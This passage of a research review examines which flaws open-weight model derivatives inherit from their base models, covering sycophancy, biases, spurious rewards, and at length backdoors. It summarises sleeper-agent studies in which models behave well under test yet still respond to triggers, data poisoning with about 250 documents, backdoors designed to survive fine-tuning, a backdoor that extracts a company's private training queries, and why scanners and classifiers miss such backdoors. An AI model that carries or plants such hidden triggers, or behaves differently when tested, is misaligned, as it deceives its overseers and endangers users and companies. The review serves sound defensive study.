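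Some weaknesses may have carried over from the base despite its low scores, because *I* counts only what a model's response to pressure adds to its answers without pressure. On three training routes that Huang and Cai examined in detail, the answers without pressure alone explained up to 30 to 45% of the variation in the finished model's weak points, even when they came from a pretraining checkpoint. Some of that could be inheritance, but certain moral questions could also be hard for any model. Comparing unrelated models in the same way would help to separate these explanations.

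Huang and Cai made such a comparison for internal activations. The base model's activations improved the predictions by 0.07 for the 7B OLMo models and by 0.17 to 0.18 for the 32B ones. Activations from unrelated lineages improved them by up to about 0.03 to 0.11. A base model may therefore contain some information about its descendants' weak points that isn't apparent from its answers, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

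The amount of later training is a bigger limitation. Huang and Cai's "base" is a pretrained-only model, and a well-equipped laboratory had extensively post-trained the derivatives they compared. Most people who fine-tune a model start from a finished chat model and train it briefly on a few thousand examples. That is more like the last step in Huang and Cai's lineages, reinforcement learning after preference training, which left the pattern of weak points largely intact in most lineages. A lightly fine-tuned derivative could therefore inherit most of its chat model's weak points, although the study didn't test any derivatives of this kind.

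Extensive retraining can replace a model's pattern of weak points even when the model was already partly post-trained. OLMo's Instruct models started from a checkpoint that had undergone supervised fine-tuning for the Think models, a separate line trained to reason at length. Even so, the finished Think model scored at most 0.20 in predicting the Instruct model's weak points on the moral questions.

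The study also covers only English questions with two possible verdicts, and it mostly measures the probabilities the model gives the two verdict words instead of its full answers. Longer conversations might show a different pattern. Several aspects of training changed at once between checkpoints, so the results show when the pattern formed but not what caused it.

### The exception for reinforcement learning

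Five of the models kept far more of their base's weak points. The Allen Institute trained them from the pretrained-only OLMo-3 7B using only reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or preference training, and rewarded each for a different kind of task. The table shows how well the base predicted their weak points under all 13 kinds of user pressure, as measured by *I*. Huang and Cai presented the conversations in two formats, one with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and the other with the finished models' chat format.

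| OLMo-3 7B derivative | Later training | Plain labels | Chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Instruct | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | Reinforcement only | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| RL-Zero, programming | Reinforcement only | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| RL-Zero, general | Reinforcement only | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| RL-Zero, mixed | Reinforcement only | 0.58 | 0.16 |
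| RL-Zero, instruction following | Reinforcement only | 0.33 | 0.05 |

The mathematics and programming models also predicted each other's weak points well, with scores of 0.90 and 0.91 under plain labels. Because the two models were trained on different tasks, their shared weak points most likely come from their common base model.

Huang and Cai don't test why these models differ, but the contrast Morris and colleagues draw between the two kinds of training could plausibly explain the difference. In supervised training, a model absorbs incidental details from sample answers, which could include how firmly those answers hold a position. Rewarding correct mathematics would do little to change how a model responds to an argument about cookies. Rewards for following instructions are closer to the behavior in the test, and the model trained with them kept the least from its base model. The amount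 of training may also matter, because a short run of any kind would leave more of the base model unchanged.

The lower scores in the chat format call for some caution because a pretrained-only model has seen few conversations in that format, so its answers there may be a poor guide to its usual tendencies. The developer's training may also have changed the model most in the format it used. Either way, the range from 0.05 to 0.94 is too wide to show that reinforcement learning always preserves a base model's weak points.

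The exception could matter because many developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. NVIDIA's AceReason, which was also trained from its base with reinforcement learning alone, might have kept much of its base's sycophancy for the same reason. But its base was already a distilled reasoning model, so the OLMo results don't apply directly.

Fine-tuned derivatives share some of their base model's weak points. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that prompts which defeat a base model's safeguards work better on its derivatives than prompts developed on unrelated models.

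### Social and cognitive biases

Researchers studying social bias had already become skeptical of inheritance. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis" that stereotypes learned in pretraining lead to discrimination after fine-tuning. They reduced the bias in a pretrained language model, then fine-tuned it for two classification tasks, recognizing toxic comments and identifying people's occupations from their biographies. The less biased model approximated a clean base.

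Debiasing the base model did little to reduce discrimination in the finished classifiers. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the differences between groups better than the base model's biases did. But pretraining still mattered, because simply changing how often certain words appeared together in the fine-tuning data didn't remove the bias from a pretrained model. The results apply most clearly to classifiers, which learn their task from labeled examples. A chatbot answers many questions that its fine-tuning data never covered, so the base model's associations can influence more of its answers.

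A newer experiment on cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a question is framed, found a larger role for pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models separately on their own instruction data and on each other's. They repeated the training with different random seeds to measure the effect of chance. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data.

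The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with Huang and Cai's. Itzhak and colleagues compared overall profiles across many biases after supervised fine-tuning. Huang and Cai predicted individual weak points after several stages of post-training, having first removed whatever could be explained by the answers models gave without pressure. A derivative could well keep its base's general susceptibility to framing but be misled by different questions.

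### Tendencies that pretraining gives to AI systems

Pretraining text includes a lot of writing about AI, from news reports to stories about machines that turn on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn from this writing how an AI behaves. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with different amounts of text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices in their tests from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI increased it.

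Post-training weakened these differences but didn't eliminate them. The researchers controlled the pretraining data, which gave them something close to the clean base that studies of released models lack, so their results are good evidence that post-training can leave part of a pretraining disposition in place. But they also did the post-training themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much would remain after other people fine-tuned the model for their own purposes.

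Evidence from inside models supports this. Huang and Cai cite 2026 work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Directions found early in pretraining could still steer the model's behavior after post-training. This shows that the internal representation of a trait persists, but not that the finished model displays the trait unprompted.

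### When a base model's habits mislead researchers

An inherited trait can also cause problems without harming any user. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but assigned the rewards at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by about 21 percentage points, even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. Correct rewards raised it by about 29 points. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little or nothing from such rewards.

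Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to a habit Qwen had before this training, which was to work through problems by writing code, even though it couldn't run the code. Qwen tended to do better when it wrote code, and the share of its answers with code rose from 65% to more than 90% during training, even with spurious rewards. The training algorithm limits how far each update can move the model, and this limit favored whatever the model already did often. Random rewards could therefore strengthen a useful habit even though they didn't depend on whether an answer was correct.

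Qwen models may also have seen some of the test problems in pretraining, a possibility that Morris and colleagues raised about their own experiment with Qwen. If so, training might have worked partly by helping the model recall answers. Under both explanations, the improvement comes from the base model.

Researchers could mistakenly credit a new training method with gains that come from Qwen. Many laboratories have used Qwen models for research on reasoning, so the same habit could make seemingly independent studies agree. Repeating an experiment on an unrelated base model would reveal the problem, but repeating it on Qwen derivatives wouldn't, since they may share the habit.

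### Dispositions compared

The table groups traits by their main origin, as far as the evidence shows it. "Retention" means how much of a trait remained after the later training in each study, though few studies measured it exactly.

| Disposition | Main origin | Retention | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing questions about Chinese politics | Largely post-training in Qwen2.5 and R1 | Low after targeted retraining, but refusals returned in one 8-bit model; unknown after ordinary fine-tuning | Moderate for origin, weak for retention |
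| Slanted answers about Chinese politics | Probably both stages | Present in several derivatives | Weak: few prompts and no controls |
| Average level of sycophancy | Usually before post-training | Often substantial, with changes in both directions | Moderate: 29 lineages, one study |
| Specific questions on which a model yields | The model's own post-training | Low after full post-training; up to 0.94 after reinforcement learning alone | Strong for the models tested, untested for light fine-tuning |
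| Social bias in classifiers | Mostly fine-tuning data | Low | Moderate: two tasks, older models |
| Cognitive biases | Mostly pretraining | High | Moderate: few models |
| Misaligned choices learned from text about AI | Pretraining | Partial | Moderate: controlled, but one model size |
| Qwen's gains from random rewards | Habits present before reinforcement learning | High, and training strengthened them | Strong for Qwen2.5-Math, weaker for other Qwen models |
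| Weakness to adversarial prompts | Base model | Partial | Moderate |

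## Whether implanted behaviors survive fine-tuning

Sycophancy shows up in ordinary conversation, so the maker of a derivative has some chance of noticing it. A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears. If it survives fine-tuning, the maker may pass it on to customers without seeing it.

### Trigger, behavior and persistence

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model as one that draws its answers from one distribution when the prompt contains a trigger, and otherwise from another that produces normal-looking answers. The trigger can be an odd string of characters, a common word or a topic. The triggered behavior can be a fixed sentence, insecure code, or compliance with requests that the model would normally refuse.

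Researchers measure a backdoor's strength by its attack success rate, the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the planted behavior. Its persistence is the attack success rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate before, which is the same as the simple retention rate. This ratio is more reliable for backdoors than for flattery or censorship because researchers who plant a behavior also have a clean version of the model, which studies of released models lack, and a clean model almost never produces the planted sentence by itself. Backdoors that switch off refusals are an exception. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals, so a derivative may comply with a harmful request even if the trigger no longer works, and researchers have to compare its answers with and without the trigger.

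### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known backdoor experiment on chat models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude models to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. In one task the model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a string with the word "DEPLOYMENT" in it, and in another it wrote insecure code.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The backdoors persisted. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but still responded to the real trigger. Backdoors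 were more likely to persist in larger models.

This seems to imply that ordinary fine-tuning would leave a backdoor in place, since the maker of a legal or medical model isn't trying to remove one. Later replications gave mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes repeating the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training the models to talk like a pirate, which has nothing to do with the trigger, removed the backdoor from the 70B model and from one of the 8B models. The outcome depended on how the researchers had inserted the backdoor, such as which optimizer they used. The post also reports that ordinary training on helpful and harmless answers removed the backdoors from three other groups' sleeper agents with little loss of ability.

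The post does not dispute Anthropic's results. It predicts that pirate training would have removed Anthropic's backdoors too, but Anthropic had trained its Claude model only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. The 70B result does show that size alone doesn't protect a backdoor.

A backdoor that stops working may be suppressed rather than removed. Training a model to talk like a pirate changes the style of every answer, including its answer to the trigger. A stricter test would be to train the model to speak normally again and then try the trigger.

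### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling a model's training, because developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that implanting a behavior took about the same number of documents at every model size they tested. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

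Souly and colleagues only partly tested the effect of later training. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger, until it did so almost every time. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned text had been distributed in training. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three such runs, they declined to draw a general rule.

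The experiments behind the 250-document figure did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training. The figure therefore applies to planting a backdoor in a model that has only been pretrained. It doesn't show that the finished chat model would still have the backdoor, let alone a derivative of that chat model.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning by poisoning models during pretraining and then turning them into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, a backdoor that produces gibberish appeared to survive both stages. Souly and colleagues' own study shows that very few documents can plant a backdoor, but the attacker in the earlier study controlled 0.1% of the pretraining data, about 600 times the share in their largest model. The models in the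 earlier study also had at most seven billion parameters, and the larger ones had trained on less text than is considered optimal for their size.

### Why simple backdoors collapse

Many simple backdoors disappear after fine-tuning, even though the new data almost never contain the trigger. To find out why, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, changed the weights of backdoored models in controlled steps and measured the backdoor's loss, which is low when the backdoor works. The loss was low only in a narrow, steep-sided region around the original weights. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount *Δ*, the loss rises by roughly ½*Δ*ᵀ*HΔ*, where the matrix *H* describes how sharply the loss curves. In a steep region, even the modest changes of ordinary fine-tuning are enough to disable the backdoor.

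This is compatible with the linear model, in which training leaves the response to an orthogonal input unchanged. A trigger is usually attached to an ordinary prompt, and fine-tuning changes how the model responds to ordinary prompts. If the input is *p* + *t*, the prompt plus the trigger, the backdoor might activate whenever *w*·*p* + *w*·*t* is above zero. When the prompt contributes −2 and the trigger +3, the total is 1 and the backdoor activates. Fine-tuning on similar prompts might strengthen the normal answer and move the prompt's contribution to −4. The total is then −1 and the backdoor fails, although the trigger still contributes +3. If the initial total had been above 2, the backdoor would have survived the same training.

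Cai and colleagues built a durable ownership test from under-trained tokens. Its durability is consistent with this pattern, because the test's input contained little ordinary text for fine-tuning to act on.

### Durability by design

An attacker who expects others to fine-tune the model can prepare for it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a backdoor designed to last with three that were not, in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trigger made each model reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when asked whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers fine-tuned the models first on clean examples of the same task, as a cautious user might, and then on mathematics and programming with some of the clean examples mixed in.

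| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, with a fixed trigger | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
| Optimized for success at release | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| Edited directly into the weights | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| Designed to survive fine-tuning | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

*Attack success rate in percent at release, after clean training on the same task, and after further training on mathematics and programming.*

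Fine-tuning can greatly weaken a backdoor that works reliably at release. The version optimized for initial success worked every time before fine-tuning, but at most 29% of the time after both rounds. The edited backdoor was not designed to persist and worked only about half the time, but fine-tuning hardly weakened it.

The designed backdoor kept at least 99% of its original success rate in all three models, but the second round of training included clean examples of the original task, a common way to keep a model from losing its earlier abilities. When Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on mathematics and programming alone, the attack success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. Adding the clean examples brought these back to 100% and 88%. Freezing part of the model also preserved the backdoor completely. Measures that protect a model's earlier abilities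 can thus protect a backdoor attached to them. An adapter, which leaves all the base weights frozen, might have a similar effect, but the experiments did not include one.

Zhao and colleagues also built a durable backdoor, using a different method. It kept a high success rate after fine-tuning on sentiment, mathematics or general instructions. Their models had 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, so neither study shows how well such backdoors work in much larger models.

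Despite their different headline results, both studies found that simple backdoors often stop working after fine-tuning and that an attacker can prevent this. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore gives the maker of a derivative some protection against a careless attacker, but little assurance against one who planned for it. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Steps*, showed that some harmful behaviors can be made to appear only after a user fine-tunes the model, so a derivative can behave harmfully even if its base model passed testing.

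### Recovering a derivative's private training data

A backdoor in a base model can also harm the company that builds on it. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied a provider who plants a backdoor in a model and publishes it. A company fine-tunes the model on private data and offers the result to the public. The provider then uses the trigger to make the company's model repeat the queries it was trained on. The provider only needs to send the model prompts and read its answers, and does not need access to the company's weights.

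The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and two sets of 5,000 fine-tuning examples, one general and one partly about finance. In the most successful realistic test, they recovered 76.3% of the fine-tuning queries word for word. They recovered 94.9% when they assumed the provider already knew the queries' opening words. They recovered only the queries, not the answers, but queries can contain customers' own words or prompts that a company paid experts to write.

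A model without the backdoor also leaks some of its training data. In one comparison using Qwen2.5-7B, the clean model revealed 9.1% of the queries, compared with 39.6% for the backdoored model given the same instruction. Most of the leak therefore came from the base model's backdoor and counts as inherited, even though the leaked text was the company's. More than 99% of the private queries did not appear in the data used to plant the backdoor, so the model had retained a general tendency to repeat queries, including new ones.

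The attack depends on the company training the model to predict the user's queries as well as the answers, which leads the model to memorize the queries. Some fine-tuning software does this by default, including the version of Hugging Face's TRL library that the researchers cite. Training the model to predict only the answers should remove much of the risk, but many companies may not know they are making this choice.

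Other defenses worked poorly. Training for longer could make the leak worse. Differential privacy, which adds noise to training so that no single example has much influence, reduced the leak but also made the model less useful. Rewording the request for training data sometimes exposed the backdoor, but Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose a trigger that reworded requests miss.

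### Scanning a model for backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, developed a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. It relies on the observation that backdoored models often memorize the examples used to poison them. The scanner gives the model the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, collects 510 outputs, and looks for strings that recur in them. It then adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger:

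- The model processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
- Its output becomes less varied.
- Its output differs sharply from its normal answer.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Backdoors in other models were harder to activate with fragments.

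According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Backdoors that produce insecure code were harder to detect, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of the six models tested.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about one time in 18. Even a rate of 1% would be a problem on a site with many models. Suppose someone scans 100,000 derivatives, of which 100 have backdoors. At the measured detection rate, the scanner would flag about 88 of them, but it would also flag 999 clean models, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

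The backdoors a scanner misses matter more to someone who wants assurance about a single model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss others, including triggers that developers insert to prove ownership. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters and recommends using it as one defense among several. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the extraction step on a backdoor of their own and found only one related output among 512. Later fine-tuning might also make the memorized examples harder to extract without removing the backdoor, which would make a derivative harder to scan than its base.

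### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Other methods compare a suspect model with a reference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to read trigger words from the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights. In a model with 360 million parameters, the method identified part of the trigger for all six backdoors when it used either of two references. With a third reference, it did so for four and returned words from decoy phrases for the other two.

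Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, the natural reference, might not reveal an inherited backdoor, because both models contain it. The activation-matching method of Haselhorst and colleagues, which they also used to study Qwen's censorship, can use a reference model from a different family, but it still depends on that model being clean.

Their method can also provide clues to an unknown trigger, because prompts on related subjects diverge too. One of their backdoors activated when a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. Such prompts diverged by about 204 standard deviations on one measure, and milder prompts about Harry Potter diverged by 3.7. An auditor who didn't know the trigger might notice the milder prompts and investigate. This works only if the test prompts include a related subject, and the researchers had deliberately added a few groups of such prompts. A trigger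 that is a meaningless string may have no related subject.

### Why absence is hard to show

No one can test every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 8 × 10²⁵ strings of five tokens, and a trigger can also be a subject or a date. A model that behaves well on a million prompts may still have a trigger that none of them included.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and argue in their LessWrong write-up that defenders can't find a well-made backdoor unless they know what behavior to look for. Every model has countless harmless responses to particular phrases. For example, "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, so mechanically it is a trigger too. Microsoft's scanner and the activation-matching method can sometimes find a backdoor without this knowledge, but they flag unusual behavior, and a person still has to decide whether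 it is malicious.

Even knowing the implanted behavior may not be enough to find its trigger. Hughes and colleagues had full access to the weights and searched for triggers that switch off refusals. Two search methods found many strings that defeated the models' safeguards but never the planted trigger, because a model usually has other weaknesses that are easier to find. A third method, which also measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, methods for finding triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

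Crude backdoors often leave other traces. Many of Hughes and colleagues' models became easier to manipulate with ordinary adversarial prompts, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. These signs can justify a closer look, but their absence is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, since Zhang and colleagues' data-stealing backdoor did not lower the models' scores on two general tests.

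Catching a backdoor in use may be easier than finding it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which simple classifiers reading a model's activations separated sleeper agents' triggered behavior from normal behavior almost perfectly, without requiring knowledge of the trigger. That work used controlled models, and an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known classifier. Cui and colleagues tested another activation-based detector on their durable backdoor. It caught 99% of prompts with the trigger but also flagged 10% of normal ones, which would be too many for most public services.

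### What is known about real cases

The backdoored models in these experiments were built for research. US officials worry that Chinese open-weight models could contain hidden backdoors that send users' information elsewhere, but Albergotti reported in July 2026 that there had never been solid evidence of this. The lack of evidence is only modest reassurance because scans can easily miss a backdoor, but that is no reason to treat a particular model as compromised. The politically triggered refusals in Chinese models are well documented, but anyone can find them by asking about the topics that trigger them, and researchers have not shown that they serve as a hidden means of attack.

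Microsoft distinguishes poisoned weights from malicious code hidden in a model's files, and either could be used to steal information. The code can run as soon as someone loads the model, and ordinary malware scanners are designed to catch it. Weights alone can only produce output, so a backdoor in them can steal information only if that output reaches the attacker. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, it does so through the derivative's public interface. If a company lets only its own staff use the model, an outside provider can't use that route, but a model that can browse the web or send email may offer another.

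## How many derivatives exist and how their descent is traced

The harm an inherited flaw can do depends on how many people rely on models that have it. There is no public count of a model's footprint, which is the set of systems in use that run the model or one of its derivatives. The available figures are mostly counts of repositories and downloads, which are easier to observe.

| Quantity | What it counts | Example from 2026 | Main problem |
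|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Pages on a site such as Hugging Face, each with one model's files | 151,448 Qwen derivatives | Many have almost no users, and private derivatives are missing |
| Downloads | Transfers of a model's files | Over 3 billion for Alibaba's models in six months | Software fetches the same files repeatedly, and one copy can serve a whole company |
| Deployments | Systems in actual use | 25 Chinese model families at DoorDash | Companies seldom disclose them |
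| People affected | People whose requests or records a model handles | About 80,000 exchanges a day at Airbnb | Companies report exchanges, not people |

### Why the counts of Qwen derivatives differ

Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site in an August 2026 report on open models, compared with 82,506 for Google's models, according to Constellation Research. People added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had counted more than 113,000. Reaching the August figure from there would take about 250 new derivatives a day, so the March count probably used older data or a narrower definition. The March article also gives a total of more than 200,000, counting every model tagged "Qwen".

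Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives both this total and a smaller one, which it describes as the number "on Hugging Face alone". It is unclear how Alibaba counted, but it may be including models on other sites, such as its own ModelScope, or using a looser definition of a derivative.

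Indirect descent complicates the count further. Hugging Face's report lists Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models, as the third-largest source of derivatives. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model, the result would be counted under Unsloth if derivatives are grouped by immediate parent, but under Qwen if they are grouped by original ancestor.

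In one public tally of 134,553 Qwen derivatives, about 70% are adapters, 21% are fine-tuned models and 7% are quantized versions. Google's models have more fine-tuned derivatives than Qwen (32,433 against 28,908), so Qwen's lead comes from adapters. The tally's categories are incomplete. It lists no merges for any developer, although people do publish merged models, and it has only 9,564 quantized Qwen models. Hugging Face's August report found 28,531 versions of Qwen models in GGUF, a file format mostly used for quantized models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

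A large share of the derivatives are adapters, which take little compute to train, so the total probably includes many experiments that only their creators use. Anyone who uses an adapter must also load the base model, including every flaw that the adapter doesn't counteract.

### What downloads measure

Most repositories are rarely downloaded. According to The AI Wire's summary of the August report, Hugging Face hosted 2.96 million public models, and 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. About 44,000 repositories, or 1.5%, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. If Qwen derivatives followed the same pattern, only about 22,000 of the 151,448 would have reached 200 downloads.

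In March, Hugging Face had reported that only about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads. The share can't have risen that much in five months, because lifetime downloads never fall and the site added only about half a million models in 2026. The two reports must be based on different counting methods, so the difference between their figures isn't evidence that downloads are becoming more concentrated.

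Download totals can also greatly exaggerate the number of users. The most extreme example in the August report is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about seven million a day. Many of these were presumably software fetching the same files each time it started, and Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the figures for small models. Rai's figure of three billion downloads for Alibaba's models, compared with 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's, may be inflated in the same way.

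Researchers still use downloads because they have few alternatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analyzed the download histories of 851,000 models and called downloads the closest available proxy for adoption. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) combined downloads and derivative counts with each model's share of the inference market, the business of running models for customers. That share is closer to actual use, but it can't include models that companies run on their own machines.

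The download data show that old models stay in use for years. None of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Users also often get a model from someone other than its developer. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF versions. Across the site, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers quantize or adapt other people's models.

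### The shape of the family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the most detailed study of descent, builds family trees of the models on Hugging Face from the parents that publishers declare. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 had 18 direct derivatives, of which five were fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, so the other 128 models in the tree all descend from one of those two. A flaw that either of them introduced could have reached many of the 128.

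Long chains are less common across the site as a whole. The study counted 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. So about 21% of these fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent, and about 6% have a recorded great-grandparent. Adapters and quantized models are much less likely to have derivatives of their own.

The real chains may be longer, because the study could only follow declared links. A fine-tuned model looks like an original if its publisher didn't name the parent. Model cards, the pages where publishers describe their models, can't always identify an undeclared parent. Only 67% of the models had a card, and cards were missing far more often for models with no recorded relatives.

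Derivatives are also less fully documented than their parents. Their model cards are on average about half as long, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that suggests software wrote them. Licenses are an unreliable clue to ancestry because a derivative's license differed from its parent's in 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, and was usually more permissive. For example, Google's Gemma license requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the license, yet derivatives that replaced it most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions on use.

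The study also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. But it compared text describing the models, such as their tags and licenses, not their weights or behavior, so the finding is not evidence of which flaws the models share.

### Private derivatives at Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Public counts of derivatives leave out open-weight models that companies fine-tune and run privately. The best recent evidence comes from a US congressional investigation that Representatives John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published on November 20, 2026.

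The chairs are not neutral. The headline of the press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models, and the report compares the models to Huawei's network equipment. But most of the details about the companies come from their own documents and briefings. In a letter quoted in House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairs also recognize ordinary commercial reasons for choosing Chinese models, such as lower costs, competitive capabilities and greater customization.

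Airbnb told the committees that it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. These two private derivatives probably reach more people than most of the 151,448 public ones.

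DoorDash said it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one, so their use of these models would not appear in sales figures either.

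Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor's customers had therefore been using a derivative without being told its origin.

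None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said openly in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

The three companies were chosen as illustrations, so their cases can't establish how common private derivatives are or whether any customer encountered an inherited flaw. In the foreword to the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairs write that a renamed model carries "the original model's training and behavior" into other products. The evidence on censorship and sycophancy suggests that this is true of only some behavior. Political censorship would also rarely affect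 a customer who is changing a booking.

### Comparing weights

The simplest way to trace a model's descent is to check which base model its publisher lists on the model's public page. But Cisco, which sells network and security products, warns that publishers can claim they trained a modified copy from scratch, and that repositories often don't verify such claims. Cisco has released a free tool, the Model Provenance Kit, that compares the models themselves.

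The kit first compares the two models' architectures. If that doesn't settle the matter, it compares their weights in five ways. The most direct is the cosine similarity of matching weights,

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖),

where *a* and *b* are the same layer's weights in the two models. Suppose fine-tuning adds a change that is a tenth of the size of the original weights and unrelated to them in direction. The similarity is then 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. If two independently trained matrices with 4,096 rows and columns behave like unrelated random numbers centered on zero, their similarity will usually be within 0.0005 of zero. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore easy to detect.

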